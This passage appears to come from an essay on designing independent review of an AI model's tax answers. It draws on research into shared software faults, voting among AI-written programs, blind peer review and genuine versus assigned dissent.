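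This gap is a particular problem for life-critical systems because their required failure rates are too low to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at that level, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

In recent experiments with AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues attributed many joint failures partly to ambiguity in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had given the same specification to human programmers, thought that none of their shared faults came from ambiguity. Both could be right, since people and AI agents may make mistakes for different reasons. The cause matters because clearer wording can't correct a shared misconception, which calls for a reviewer who doesn't hold it.

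Voting also improved the reliability of the agents' programs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures in a million tests. Nogueira and colleagues saw a smaller gain on their programming problems, where combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. They also found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same fault, so a low overlap in failures on one set of tests may overstate how different two sources are.

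Knight and Leveson suggested looking for common failures and designing against them instead of relying on chance to make people differ. The tax team could assign each reviewer a different method. One could start from the statute, another from the client's figures, and a third could recalculate the tax with a separate program. The team would then plant errors to check whether the methods miss different ones.

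### Blind review

Hiding information can remove one shared cause of error. If two reviewers both know that a senior accountant wrote an answer, they may both trust it too much. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, 2017) describes a test of this at a computer science conference, where each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were about 1.6 times as high among reviewers who saw the names, and the odds for a paper from a top company were about 2.1 times as high. The experiment can't show which group judged better, because a good reputation may be evidence of quality.

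In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. They sent reviewers at an orthopaedics journal a fabricated paper containing deliberate errors, supposedly by two prominent surgeons. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not, but the two groups found about the same number of errors.

The tax team should therefore hide the writer's identity, the "checked" badge and earlier verdicts, because they all push reviewers in the same direction. Hiding them is unlikely to help anyone notice an outdated rule. Blinding can also remove information a reviewer may need, such as which edition of a guide the writer used.

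### Genuine and assigned dissent

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a person who truly held a minority view prompted more and better ideas from others than a devil's advocate did. In a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, groups whose members really disagreed at the start searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with an appointed dissenter. Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Ideas and information searches are only indirect measures of whether a group catches its errors, so genuine dissent may have less of an advantage in a correction loop.

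There is also a statistical reason to treat the two differently. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and an accountant who can choose whether to object does so for 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 10% to 57%. If the team tells her to object to every answer, her objection leaves the chance at 10%, so only her reasons can change anyone's mind, and somebody has to check them.

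A model grader told to argue that an answer is wrong will produce an argument whether or not the answer is right, so the team shouldn't count the result as a vote. The team can still check the argument's points against the law or a calculation.

A team can find genuine dissent most easily in the verdicts reviewers wrote down before they talked. If one reviewer disagreed with the rest, the team can ask that person to explain first. It shouldn't recruit a reviewer for being contrary, because someone who objects to most answers provides little more information than someone told to object.
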